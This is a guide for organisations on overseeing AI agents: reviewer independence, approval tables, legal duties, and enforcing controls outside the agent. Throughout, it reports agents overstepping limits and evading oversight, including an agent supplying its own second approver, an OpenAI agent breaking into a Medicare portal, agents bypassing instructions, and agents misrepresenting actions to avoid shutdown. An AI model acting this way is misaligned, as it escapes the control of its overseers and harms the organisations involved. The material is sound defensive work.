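Many organisations require two approvals for their largest payments. This is a form of separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or program can complete it alone. Suppose either reviewer can stop an action, and each catches 13.6% of harmful ones, as testers did in Anthropic's coding study. If they judge independently, both will miss about 75% of harmful actions (0.864 × 0.864), so together they catch about 25%.

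Real pairs of reviewers will usually do worse. The second reviewer adds nothing if they see the first one's approval and follow it, or if both rely on the same screen and it shows false information.

| Each reviewer catches | Pair, fully independent | Pair, second adds nothing half the time | Pair, second never adds anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 25% | 19% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 84% | 72% | 60% |
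| 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

The calculation also assumes that neither reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If each one's catch rate falls from 13.6% to 7%, the pair catches 13.5%, so the company has doubled the work without catching more than one reviewer did alone. A second reviewer also adds false alarms, since two independent reviewers who each refuse 5% of harmless requests will together refuse almost 10%.

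A second reviewer is most useful when they check different evidence from the first. One could call the supplier while the other compares the change with past invoices, and neither should see the other's decision before making their own. They should preferably report to different managers. Having two reviewers also protects each of them, because anyone trying to bully or bribe a payment through has to succeed twice. The approval system has to count people rather than accounts, since an agent may supply its own second reviewer, as happened in the AISI incident.

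### Is manipulation or overload the greater danger?

Specialists emphasise different risks. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned about people losing attention and skill as they supervise agents, which can happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues treat misleading explanations as a security risk in their own right. Nobody has counted how many harmful approvals each problem causes in ordinary organisations.

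Overload is certainly more common. Every organisation with too many approval requests faces it daily, and the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands did so even though no one was arguing for those commands. The AISI incident happened under conditions few businesses would reproduce, and people stopped the attack. On this view, a company that prepares for a scheming agent while its reviewer clicks through 200 requests a day has its priorities wrong.

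But a lighter workload wouldn't remove the danger of manipulation. Li's participants had only three tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, and more than nine in ten of those given the weakest warning noticed nothing. Accounts departments also face criminals who make a living from false bank details, with or without AI agents.

Deception and overload can overlap, because AI may persuade mainly by producing more claims than people can check. For most routine work, an organisation should first reduce the number of requests. For changes to payees, access rights or anything else an outsider could profit from, it should assume that somebody will try to deceive the reviewer and require an independent check, such as a call to the supplier. The reviewer will need time for this, because a call takes several minutes and someone with 200 requests waiting is unlikely to make it.

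## What should policy and governance staff decide?

Policy and governance staff have to decide which tasks an agent may do, which of its actions need approval, who may approve them, who owns the remaining risk, and when the agent gets more or less freedom. They also have to decide, for example, that a change of bank details needs a phone call, and that the reviewer gets the time to make it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations write legal accountability and risk ownership for agents into their policies. They leave the contents of those policies largely to each organisation.

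### Which tasks an agent may do

Some tasks don't suit an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises weighing an agent's risks against its benefits, and notes that ordinary software following fixed steps may be better for some uses. Such software can match an invoice number to an order number, while an agent is more useful for reading a supplier's rambling email about a partial delivery.

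A permission should describe the task specifically enough for someone to check whether the agent has kept to it. "Draft updates to supplier records from emails in the purchasing mailbox" is specific enough, but "help accounts payable" is not. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want explicit "do-not-do" rules.

Two companies in IMDA's case studies set limits of this kind. At Bank of Singapore, agents extract figures from a client's financial documents and draft a memo on the source of the client's wealth, but they can't start work on their own or decide whether to accept the client. The drug company MSD restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems by default, because vendors may not have thoroughly tested their agents on other platforms.

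### Sorting actions by risk

The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, but give no scale. IMDA lists factors that help in judging impact and likelihood. Impact is higher if the agent can reach sensitive data or change records as well as read them. Errors are more likely if the task is complex, if the agent chooses its own steps, or if it reads material from outside the organisation.

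A rough calculation shows why these ratings matter. Suppose two in every 100 delivery reminders are wrong and each mistake costs £5. The expected loss is 10p per reminder, so a check that costs 20p in staff time loses money even if it catches every mistake. Now suppose one in 500 changes of bank details is fraudulent and would cost £64,000. The expected loss is £128 per change, so a £4 phone check pays for itself if it stops at least one in 30 of these frauds.

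That kind of calculation is unreliable for fraud, because criminals choose their targets. If they discover that a company changes bank details without calling anyone, the one-in-500 figure no longer applies. Governance staff should therefore treat misuse as likely for any action an outsider could profit from. They should also require approval for any action that could cause a loss the company couldn't survive, even if the expected loss is small.

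An action can often be undone only for a limited time, as with the old bank details. IMDA warns that a change may be hard to undo once it has led to a contract or sale. The rating should record who can undo the action, by when and at what cost.

Another IMDA case study comes from Dayos, a business software company that gave its internal IT requests to an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. People handle the remaining 10% themselves, including security changes.

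Dayos puts password resets in the first group, as low in severity and fully reversible. That is probably right for most employees. But if a reviewer can log in with only a password, an impostor who gets it reset can approve payments in the reviewer's name, and another reset won't undo those payments. The rating has to depend on whose password it is.

The risk of an action also depends on what the agent did before it. Reading a public web page does no damage, but the page may contain a prompt injection that affects what the agent does next. A sensible rule would let the agent read the page freely, then require approval before it sends anything outside the company.

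### An approval table for five actions

This invented table applies those ratings to the procurement agent:

| Action | Risk | Who approves | Evidence required | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Low impact, nothing to undo | Nobody, because a standing rule allows it | None beforehand; the log keeps the address | The agent reads it |
| Archive an unused supplier record | Low impact, easy to restore | An accounts clerk, who can object | Date of the last order, and no unpaid invoices | The agent archives it after two working days |
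| Send a file to an outside auditor | High impact if the file holds the wrong data, and impossible to recall | The manager responsible for the data | The recipient, the original instruction and the source of the file's contents | The file stays inside the company |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High impact, attractive to criminals, reversible only until payment | A designated reviewer in accounts payable | Confirmation by a call to the number already on file | The old details stay and the request closes |
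| Delete audit records | High impact, permanent, and may hide other actions | The head of internal audit and the records manager, separately | An expired retention period, and legal staff's confirmation that no dispute or investigation needs the records | The records stay and the request remains in quarantine |

Silence allows an action only in the first two rows, where a mistake costs little.

The last row follows the six agencies' advice to quarantine any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. Since the requester may be malicious, the table has two other people approve any deletion. A person should then delete the records,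 so that the agent never needs write access to them.

Staff also can't let the agent decide when the table applies. If it classified its own actions, it might label a deletion as routine cleanup, and no reviewer would hear about it. The agencies do want agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. Staff can follow both recommendations by letting the agent ask for more approvals than the table requires, but never fewer.

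IMDA suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour as well, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Separate software can measure the route, so the decision to require approval doesn't depend on the agent's judgement either.

### Who may approve

IMDA advises, as a rule of thumb, that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. The same limit should apply to approvals. If a clerk may authorise payments of up to £5,000, she shouldn't be able to approve one of £64,000 just because an agent prepared it. Otherwise staff could use agents to get around the company's signing limits.

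The policy should name a deputy for each reviewer, with the same training and authority. Otherwise, when a reviewer is on holiday, whoever is available will handle the approvals.

### What makes a reviewer's authority real

People on the list of approvers can refuse a bad request only if they know the work well enough to recognise it and have enough time to check it. Planted requests can test their knowledge, and governance staff can use the approval record to see whether they are taking enough time. If the median approval of a change to a supplier's bank details takes eight seconds, at least half of these changes are being approved without a call to the supplier. IMDA recommends monitoring reviewers' response times and how often they overrule the agent.

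She also needs access to more than the approval screen, including the accounts system, the supplier's file and whoever asked for the change. Reviewers sometimes lack this access because their organisation has applied least privilege to them too strictly.

The reviewer's independence is harder to arrange. The purchasing manager wants deliveries to arrive, so he shouldn't set the reviewer's pay or write her appraisal. In a company of six people that separation may be impossible, so the owner or an outside accountant might have to approve the largest changes.

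Finally, her refusal has to stop the action, and the agent shouldn't be able to attempt it another way. If she suspects a wider problem, she should be able to pause the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency listed pausing or stopping a system among the powers of authorised staff when it announced its guidance on agents in June (DTA, 2026).

One way to test whether reviewers can refuse requests is to look for refusals that were not later overturned. If a team has approved several thousand high-impact requests and nobody can find one such refusal, either the agent has been remarkably good at making acceptable requests or the reviewers can't really say no. Planting requests that should be refused can help show which.

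### Does a named reviewer just become the person to blame?

Suppose a company sends one reviewer 200 requests a day and logs her name beside every approval, though it knows from planted tests that she catches only a small share of the harmful requests. When she approves a fraudulent one, the log shows her name but not the names of the people who set her workload, bought the agent or rejected her request for help. On this view, naming a reviewer mainly protects the people above her.

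In its guidance, the DTA tells Australian agencies to make a human accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent makes them autonomously over several steps, but it doesn't specify which human. An agency could therefore comply by choosing the most junior person who works with the system.

Removing the names would be worse, because nobody could then tell whether the right person had approved an action. A reviewer under pressure would also lose the useful reply that she won't put her name to something she hasn't checked.

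A better answer is to hold people accountable only for what they control. The reviewer answers for following the procedure honestly, including phoning the supplier. The agent's business owner, the manager whose department uses and benefits from it, answers for the results. Senior managers answer for whether the reviewers had enough time and staff. If the reviewer made the call but the fraudster was the supplier's own bookkeeper, she did her job even though the company lost the money.

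To support this division, the log should record the request as the reviewer saw it and how many others were waiting. A reviewer should also be able to state in writing that she can't review properly under present conditions. The business owner should then have to reduce the load, pause the agent or sign to accept the extra risk.

None of this guarantees fair treatment after a large loss, when managers may look for someone to discipline regardless of the policy. An investigator from outside the reviewer's management line would help. The objection is still a good reason to decline the role if it comes with responsibility but no power to stop anything.

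### Who owns the remaining risk?

Some risk remains after every precaution, and IMDA advises organisations to judge whether it is tolerable. They can often estimate it roughly. If a company expects five fraudulent changes to bank details a year, at an average loss of £20,000 each, and its reviewers catch 80% of them, it can expect to miss one a year and lose £20,000.

The business owner should accept that loss in writing if he has authority to commit £20,000. Otherwise, someone with that authority should decide. Governance staff can prepare the estimate but shouldn't accept the risk for him, because he would then benefit from the agent's savings without being accountable for its losses.

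### When autonomy grows or shrinks

The six agencies recommend starting agents with limited access and increasing their independence in stages, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand it and when to roll it back. MSD defines five levels of independence, with a light review for the lower levels and much closer scrutiny for the higher ones. It is building software to enforce its policies while agents run before it allows the higher levels.

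A short run without mistakes is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it looks. After 300 actions with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly three divided by the number of error-free actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 300 actions a day would make about three mistakes a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 actions that someone has checked and found free of errors. Even 3,000 ordinary invoices processed correctly would provide very little evidence of how the agent would respond to an attack.

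Governance staff should write down the conditions for giving an agent more autonomy before the trial begins, when nobody is yet invested in the outcome. The policy should also list events that reduce autonomy, which might include an action nobody can explain, a new underlying model, access to a new tool, or a fall in the reviewers' catch rate. Security staff should be able to reduce an agent's autonomy immediately, but restoring it should require agreement from governance staff and the business owner.

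### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of the advice so far is optional, but the EU AI Act is law, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force. Its main duties on human oversight cover only high-risk AI systems, a category based largely on how a system is used. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. An agent that scores CVs is therefore likely to count as high-risk, while the procurement agent probably doesn't, regardless of how much money it could misdirect.

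Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets design requirements for providers, and Article 26 sets obligations for deployers. The *EU AI Act Update* (2026) from the law firm Orrick describes providers as the developers of AI systems and deployers as their users. A company that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

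Neither article requires a person to approve every action or sets a minimum catch rate. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to review. Article 26's list does not include independence from the team that wants the action, so a company could meet the wording and still have the purchasing manager write the reviewer's appraisal.

These duties have not started to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

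- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above. The previous date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems that fall under the EU product safety laws in Annex I, such as AI in certain medical devices.

A high-risk system already on the market or in use before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. Legal staff should decide whether a new underlying model counts as such a change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design has not changed significantly.

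Article 4 already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. It used to require them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the amendment softened this to taking measures that support staff's AI literacy. So if the manufacturer falls under the Act, it has to do something about its reviewer's training now, even though Article 26 may never apply to the procurement agent.

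### What Australia and Singapore advise

The DTA's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* is harder to classify because it uses "must" in many sentences but describes itself as best practice guidance that agencies "are expected to apply". Dundas Lawyers call the standard it extends "non-legislative". The addendum is addressed to Australian government agencies, so private companies can borrow from it but have no duty to follow it.

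Singapore's framework is for any organisation that deploys agents. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry (MDDI) presents it as guidance that recommends measures.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Australian addendum | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Government guidance, not legislation | Advice |
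| Addressed to | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Australian government agencies | Organisations deploying agents |
| Timing | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Announced 4 June 2026 | Version 1.5, updated 5 June 2026 |
| Oversight | Systems that people can oversee, and competent people with authority to do it | A human in or on the loop, with someone accountable | Approval at significant checkpoints, with regular checks on the reviewers' effectiveness |

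The Australian addendum is stricter about moving agents from trial to use. The DTA says agencies must not go beyond early design or experiments until they have assessed their data and security as fit for the agent's level of autonomy. It also uses "must" for its kill switch requirements, but only "should" for approvals for high-impact tools and for safeguards that stop agents bypassing approvals. This seems the wrong way round, because a kill switch is of little use after an agent has skipped an approval and made an irreversible payment.

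IMDA says more about reviewers and suggests requiring them to give a written reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. It also accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, which makes the choice of checkpoints more important. The joint agency guidance is also advisory but more cautious, since the six agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

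A company outside government could reasonably combine IMDA's risk factors with the agencies' rules on approval. Legal staff should mark which parts of the resulting policy are legal duties, because managers under pressure will want to know which rules they can waive. Legal staff also need to check the data protection, employment and payment laws that apply whether or not an agent is high-risk.

### Dividing the duties

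IMDA's sample division gives permitted uses to senior leaders and security guardrails to the cybersecurity team. PwC Singapore, in another of its case studies, gives each use an owner who remains accountable for responsible use and for having suitable human oversight in place. The following division adds policy and legal staff, and limits what each group may do alone:

| Group | Main duties | What it can't do alone |
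|---|---|---|
| Policy staff | Maintain the approval table, choose which roles may approve, and review refusals and disputes | Accept the remaining risk |
| Information-security staff | Enforce the table in software, control the agent's access, and stop the agent in an emergency | Loosen a rule because it slows the agent down |
| Legal staff | Identify binding duties, set retention periods, and agree responsibilities with vendors | Decide that a lawful use is worth the risk |
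| The agent's business owner | Justify the agent's use, provide reviewers with time, and accept risk within a set limit | Approve the agent's high-impact actions or extend its autonomy |
| Senior management | Set the overall risk limit, fund the oversight, and settle disputes | Order a reviewer to approve |

A small company may have one person fill two of these roles. It should avoid having the business owner also serve as policy staff, since that person would write the rules for an agent whose savings count towards their own targets.

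### Settling a disputed approval

In another invented case, a resin supplier refuses to ship until the manufacturer pays an overdue £18,000 into a new bank account. The procurement agent drafts the change to the bank details on Thursday. The reviewer calls the number on file, but nobody answers. The purchasing manager points out that production will stop on Monday without the resin, and forwards an email from the supplier's sales director vouching for the new account.

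The reviewer holds the request because an attacker inside the supplier's email system could have written both messages. While she and the manager disagree, the old account details stay in place and the agent can't resubmit the change or send it to someone else. Each writes a short note. The manager estimates that a stoppage would cost £9,000 a day. The reviewer writes that she'll approve the change if someone at the supplier confirms the account on a phone number the company had before the request arrived.

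The policy sends such disputes to the finance director, who doesn't run purchasing. She may take over the decision and approve the change under her own name, but the reviewer's refusal stays in the log and she must also get independent confirmation. She finds a number for the supplier's head office in a 2021 contract. On Friday morning the reviewer calls it, a second bookkeeper confirms the account, and the reviewer approves the change.

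The usual wait of two full working days still applies, so the money can't leave until Wednesday. The finance director promises the supplier in writing that it will be paid that Wednesday, and the resin ships on Friday afternoon.

The six agencies recommend prioritizing reviews of cases in which a person denied an agent's action, and a disputed hold deserves the same attention. Governance staff review this hold the following week. The request was legitimate and several people lost a morning because of the hold, but the reviewer had followed the rule, so nobody faults her for it. The staff find that most supplier records contain only one telephone number, and they ask purchasing to collect a second.

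## What should information-security staff protect, and how do they respond when oversight fails?

The approval table protects the company only while software enforces it. Someone who can edit the rules, forge an approval or delete the log can get a fraudulent payment through without deceiving any reviewer. Information-security staff therefore have to secure the oversight system as carefully as the accounts system.

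### What to protect

Besides the reviewers' own login keys, six parts of the oversight system need protection:

| Part | What its loss would allow | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Someone changes "ask" to "allow" for bank details, and no reviewer hears about it | A second person approves every rule change, and agents can't edit the rules |
| Approval service (the software that delivers requests and returns decisions) | Forged approvals, or an outage that tempts staff to work around it | The accounts system verifies each approval itself, and an unanswered request changes nothing |
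| Agent credentials (the keys and passwords agents use) | An outsider acts as the agent | Each agent has its own credentials, with narrow access and a short life |
| Logs | Nobody can establish what the agent did | A separate server accepts new entries but no edits |
| Alerts | Harmful activity continues unseen | Staff send regular test alerts and investigate any that don't arrive |
| Stop controls | The agent keeps running, or an attacker shuts down every agent at once | Separate administrator accounts, and a stop route that doesn't depend on the agent's own systems |

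These protections depend on one another. Different people should control the approval rules and the logs, so that an administrator who changes a rule can't hide the change by deleting the record of it.

### Why the rule has to be outside the agent

If a company wrote "never change bank details without approval" into the agent's instructions, the agent would probably comply most of the time. But the model processes that rule together with suppliers' emails, any of which may contain a prompt injection. The agent may also break the rule without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass their system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

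If the accounts system enforces the rule, it refuses an unapproved change whatever the agent has read or concluded. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends deterministic controls of this kind, which apply fixed limits that no text the model reads can override. It contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections, which will miss some attacks.

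The company should enforce the rule on bank details in the accounts system and treat a check in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, as an extra. The Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a natural point for logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. But if an agent can run its own scripts and finds a stored password, a script might reach the accounts system without going through the harness.

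### One request from start to finish

Suppose the reviewer has called the supplier and approved the new bank account for supplier record 4471. The request then goes through four stages:

1. **Policy check.** The agent asks a policy service to make the change. The service finds the agent in the register, confirms that its task covers supplier records, and checks the reviewer's approval against the rule for bank details. If any check fails or the rules are unavailable, it refuses.
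2. **Short-lived credential.** The policy service issues a credential that allows this one change and expires after five minutes. It gives the credential directly to the tool that makes the change, so the model never sees it.
3. **Execution.** The accounts system checks the credential, compares the change with the one the reviewer approved, and updates the record.
4. **Logging.** The policy service and the accounts system each send an entry to a separate log server, where the agent has no account.

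The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the main parts of this design, including a central policy decision for each request, just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and agents with no write access to logs. To show the danger of checking permissions less often, they describe an agent that handles customer support tickets. The organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the old permission and can use account functions that should need a fresh check. The attacker then moves through a poorly separated network to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

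A thief who steals the five-minute credential can make only the change the reviewer has already approved. With a permanent password, the thief might be able to alter any supplier's record until someone noticed.

Issuing a new credential for every step can make an agent less useful, particularly for work it repeats every day. The Frontier Model Forum still lists this approach, which it calls adaptive least privilege, among its open research questions. A reasonable compromise for the procurement agent is an all-day, read-only credential for the mailbox and a new credential for each change to a record.

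Security staff can also use the separate log entries to check the agent's report of its work. If the agent reports one change but the accounts system recorded three, staff should investigate.

### Registers, networks and requests to delete logs

The register of people and agents needs extra details so that, in an emergency, security staff can look up an agent's owner, tools, credentials and stop control, and any other agents it can start. Some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents delegate work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

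Network isolation limits which systems an agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hidden instruction in a stranger's email and send the company's data to the stranger.

A procurement agent needs to read private data and untrusted content to do its job, so security staff should restrict its ability to send data out. They can let it connect only to the purchasing mailbox, the accounts system and the policy service, and send email only to addresses already on file. A hidden instruction to forward invoices to a new address would then fail. An instruction to send them to a supplier whose mailbox a criminal controls could still work, so a reviewer should also approve any sensitive file before the agent sends it.

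The approval table already requires two people to approve any request to delete audit records. The request should also alert an analyst, who can check what prompted it. The cause may be ordinary, such as a full disk, because agents produce very large logs. But an invoice agent has no obvious reason to delete audit records, so the analyst should review its recent actions before checking disk space.

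### From a reviewer's suspicion to an incident report

A reviewer may notice trouble before any software detects it. Her screen should include a "report" button that holds the request and sends the security operations centre a copy of what she saw. She should add a sentence about what looks wrong but shouldn't have to prove it.

An analyst then opens an incident report. An invented first entry might be:

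> **14:05.** The procurement agent has requested new bank details for three suppliers in ten minutes. The reviewer says all three requests mention confirmation calls that nobody on her team made. One request was approved at 13:52, with payment due tomorrow. We don't know whether other agents have read the same emails. The duty security lead and the agent's business owner have been informed. The next update is at 14:30.

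The analyst can restrict the agent to read-only access, stop it completely, or close the report and tell the reviewer why. Stopping the agent is justified here because the reviewer has already approved one of the changes and the agent is passing on false claims. The analyst on duty should be able to order the stop without finding a manager first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend automatic triggers, which can restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, before the analyst acts.

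Security staff should also tell legal staff early, because some legal deadlines for notifying regulators or customers start when an organisation becomes aware of a breach, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause.

### Stopping the agent, in order

The six agencies advise organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. They don't specify an order for the steps, but this one deals with continuing damage first:

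1. **Halt queued work.** Pause scheduled jobs and approved actions that haven't run yet, including payments.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Cancel the agent's keys and any temporary access it has already received.
3. **Isolate the system.** Cut its network connections but leave it switched on, because a shutdown may erase evidence in the computer's memory.
4. **Preserve records.** Copy the logs, the approval requests, the agent's instructions and stored memory, and the material it read.
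5. **Find related agents.** Look for sub-agents, and for other agents that share its credentials or tools or have read the same material. Stop those that may be affected.
6. **Reverse what can be reversed.** Restore altered records, starting with those that will soon lead to a payment or another permanent step.
7. **Restart only with named approval.** Security staff confirm that they have dealt with the cause, and the business owner and governance staff approve the restart under their own names.

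The first three steps should take minutes and must not depend on the agent's cooperation. Asking the agent to stop is a poor control, since the agencies warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown.

The analyst should preserve records before reversing changes because a hurried repair can overwrite evidence. But if a payment is about to go out, a colleague should call the bank while the analyst works through the list. Stopping an agent mid-task can also cause damage. For example, an agent interrupted while merging supplier records may leave half of them incomplete, so designers should build in safe stopping points.

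A restart needs care because the original problem may still be in the agent's memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can retain a false premise long after its source is gone. If the procurement agent has stored a note that three suppliers confirmed their new accounts, restarting it with the same memory could produce the same requests. The team should restore an earlier version it knows is sound, clear or check the memory, and issue new credentials.

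### What an hour's delay costs

If a team takes an hour to stop an agent that makes 20 tool calls a minute, the agent makes 1,200 calls in that time. Most may only read information, but if one in 50 changes a record, the agent makes 24 changes. If each change takes 15 minutes to check and reverse, the repair takes six hours of staff time. If the team stops the agent after five minutes, the agent has made 100 calls and two changes, and the repair takes half an hour.

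Access that continues after the stop order adds to this. If the agent's temporary credentials remain valid for 15 minutes after someone disables its account, the agent can make 300 more calls.

A limit on the number of actions is useful because it works before anyone notices a problem. If the accounts system allows the agent six changes an hour, a one-hour delay in stopping it allows at most six changes. The limit doesn't protect confidential information, though, because the agent could read 1,200 records in that hour without changing any.

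### How to rehearse a stop

The team can first practise on a copy of the procurement system. The organiser makes a test agent request several false changes, gives one of that agent's credentials to a second agent, and asks a reviewer to report a suspicion late on a Friday afternoon. The usual incident lead should be unavailable for at least one exercise. The copy may be set up differently from the live system, so the team should also test the real stop control at a quiet time, with the business owner's agreement.

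Useful measurements include:

- the time from the first harmful action to the first alert or report
- the time until a person reads that report
- the time from the decision to stop to the agent's last tool call, and the number of calls in between
- the share of planted related agents that the team finds
- the share of altered records that it restores correctly

Staff should get the time of the agent's last call from the systems it was using, because a dashboard may show "stopped" as soon as somebody presses the button, while queued calls continue to run. They should also measure how long detection takes, since the unsanctioned activity in the UK AI Security Institute incident began three days before staff noticed it.

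Even one exercise can reveal that nobody on the weekend shift has permission to revoke a credential, but it takes more than a few to establish a reliable average response time.

### How an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI was testing an experimental internal model without all the safeguards of its public products, and asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of the service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI has found no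 evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct how Services Australia, which runs the portal, responded. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, but it was already the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia.

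| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
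| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government's disclosure becomes public | 97 |

Most of the delay came before anyone at Services Australia knew about the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

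A private company should therefore monitor what its agents do to other organisations' systems as well as its own, and keep its logs long enough to investigate an incident months later. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it probably couldn't have reconstructed a June incident in August.

### Why notification took so long

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Checking first can prevent a mistaken warning, which wastes the recipient's time and may cause public alarm, but an early notice doesn't need a full explanation. OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that one of its agents appeared to have run commands on the portal's server, and sent the details later. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned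 it was "better to inform even with partial information".

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked only once a day, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. It sat there for 35 and a half hours. OpenAI's review had found no evidence of continuing access in this case, but an agent still making 20 calls a minute would have made 42,600 in that time. Organisations should monitor their reporting inbox around the clock, or at least have software alert the duty analyst when a message mentions a breach. An organisation that sends such a notice should also phone, and keep calling until a named person confirms receipt.

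When an AI agent broke into a government site, Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. Information Age describes it as the first incident of its kind in Australia. The rating may have described the damage fairly, but it was a poor basis for deciding whom to notify. Incident forms should rate damage separately from novelty and public interest, so that a minor but unusual breach still reaches senior staff quickly.

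The description of the breach also changed. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A passage from it that Gibson reproduces includes credentials among the items the model retrieved. The two accounts might refer to different kinds of credentials, but security staff shouldn't wait to find out before replacing any that could have been exposed. Each claim in an incident report needs a date and a source so that staff can correct it later.

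Australia may soon require faster reporting. On 10 November, Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. Under the published recommendations, however, officials would only have to consider time-bound reporting, with no duty or start date set, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to a reposted news story, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such protection would make sense for the same reason that a company shouldn't punish a reviewer who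 promptly reports her own mistake.

### Looking beyond the last approver

An investigation into a fraudulent payment can easily end with the finding that the reviewer didn't call the supplier, without explaining why she didn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend analysing how people, models, safeguards and tools interact, because security problems often come from these interactions rather than from one faulty part. They name two methods for this, both developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

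Investigators follow a method called Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST). They map who or what was supposed to control the agent and what information each had, then ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. The reviewer may have had 200 requests waiting, and the agent may have told her that a colleague had already called. Security staff may have switched off an alert about repeated changes to bank details because it produced too many false alarms. Disciplining the reviewer would leave these problems in place for her replacement.

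Analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), or its security version, STPA-Sec, to look for such problems before an incident. They take a control, such as the order to stop an agent, and ask how it could cause or permit harm. Someone might fail to give the order, give it when stopping is dangerous, give it too late, or lift it too soon. The team can turn each answer into a rehearsal, for example by having a manager press for a restart before anyone has checked the agent's memory.

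The company can decide separately who is accountable, based on what each person controlled. A full analysis takes a lot of work, and the agencies give no evidence that it prevents more agent incidents than a simpler review would. It is probably best kept for serious losses and near misses.

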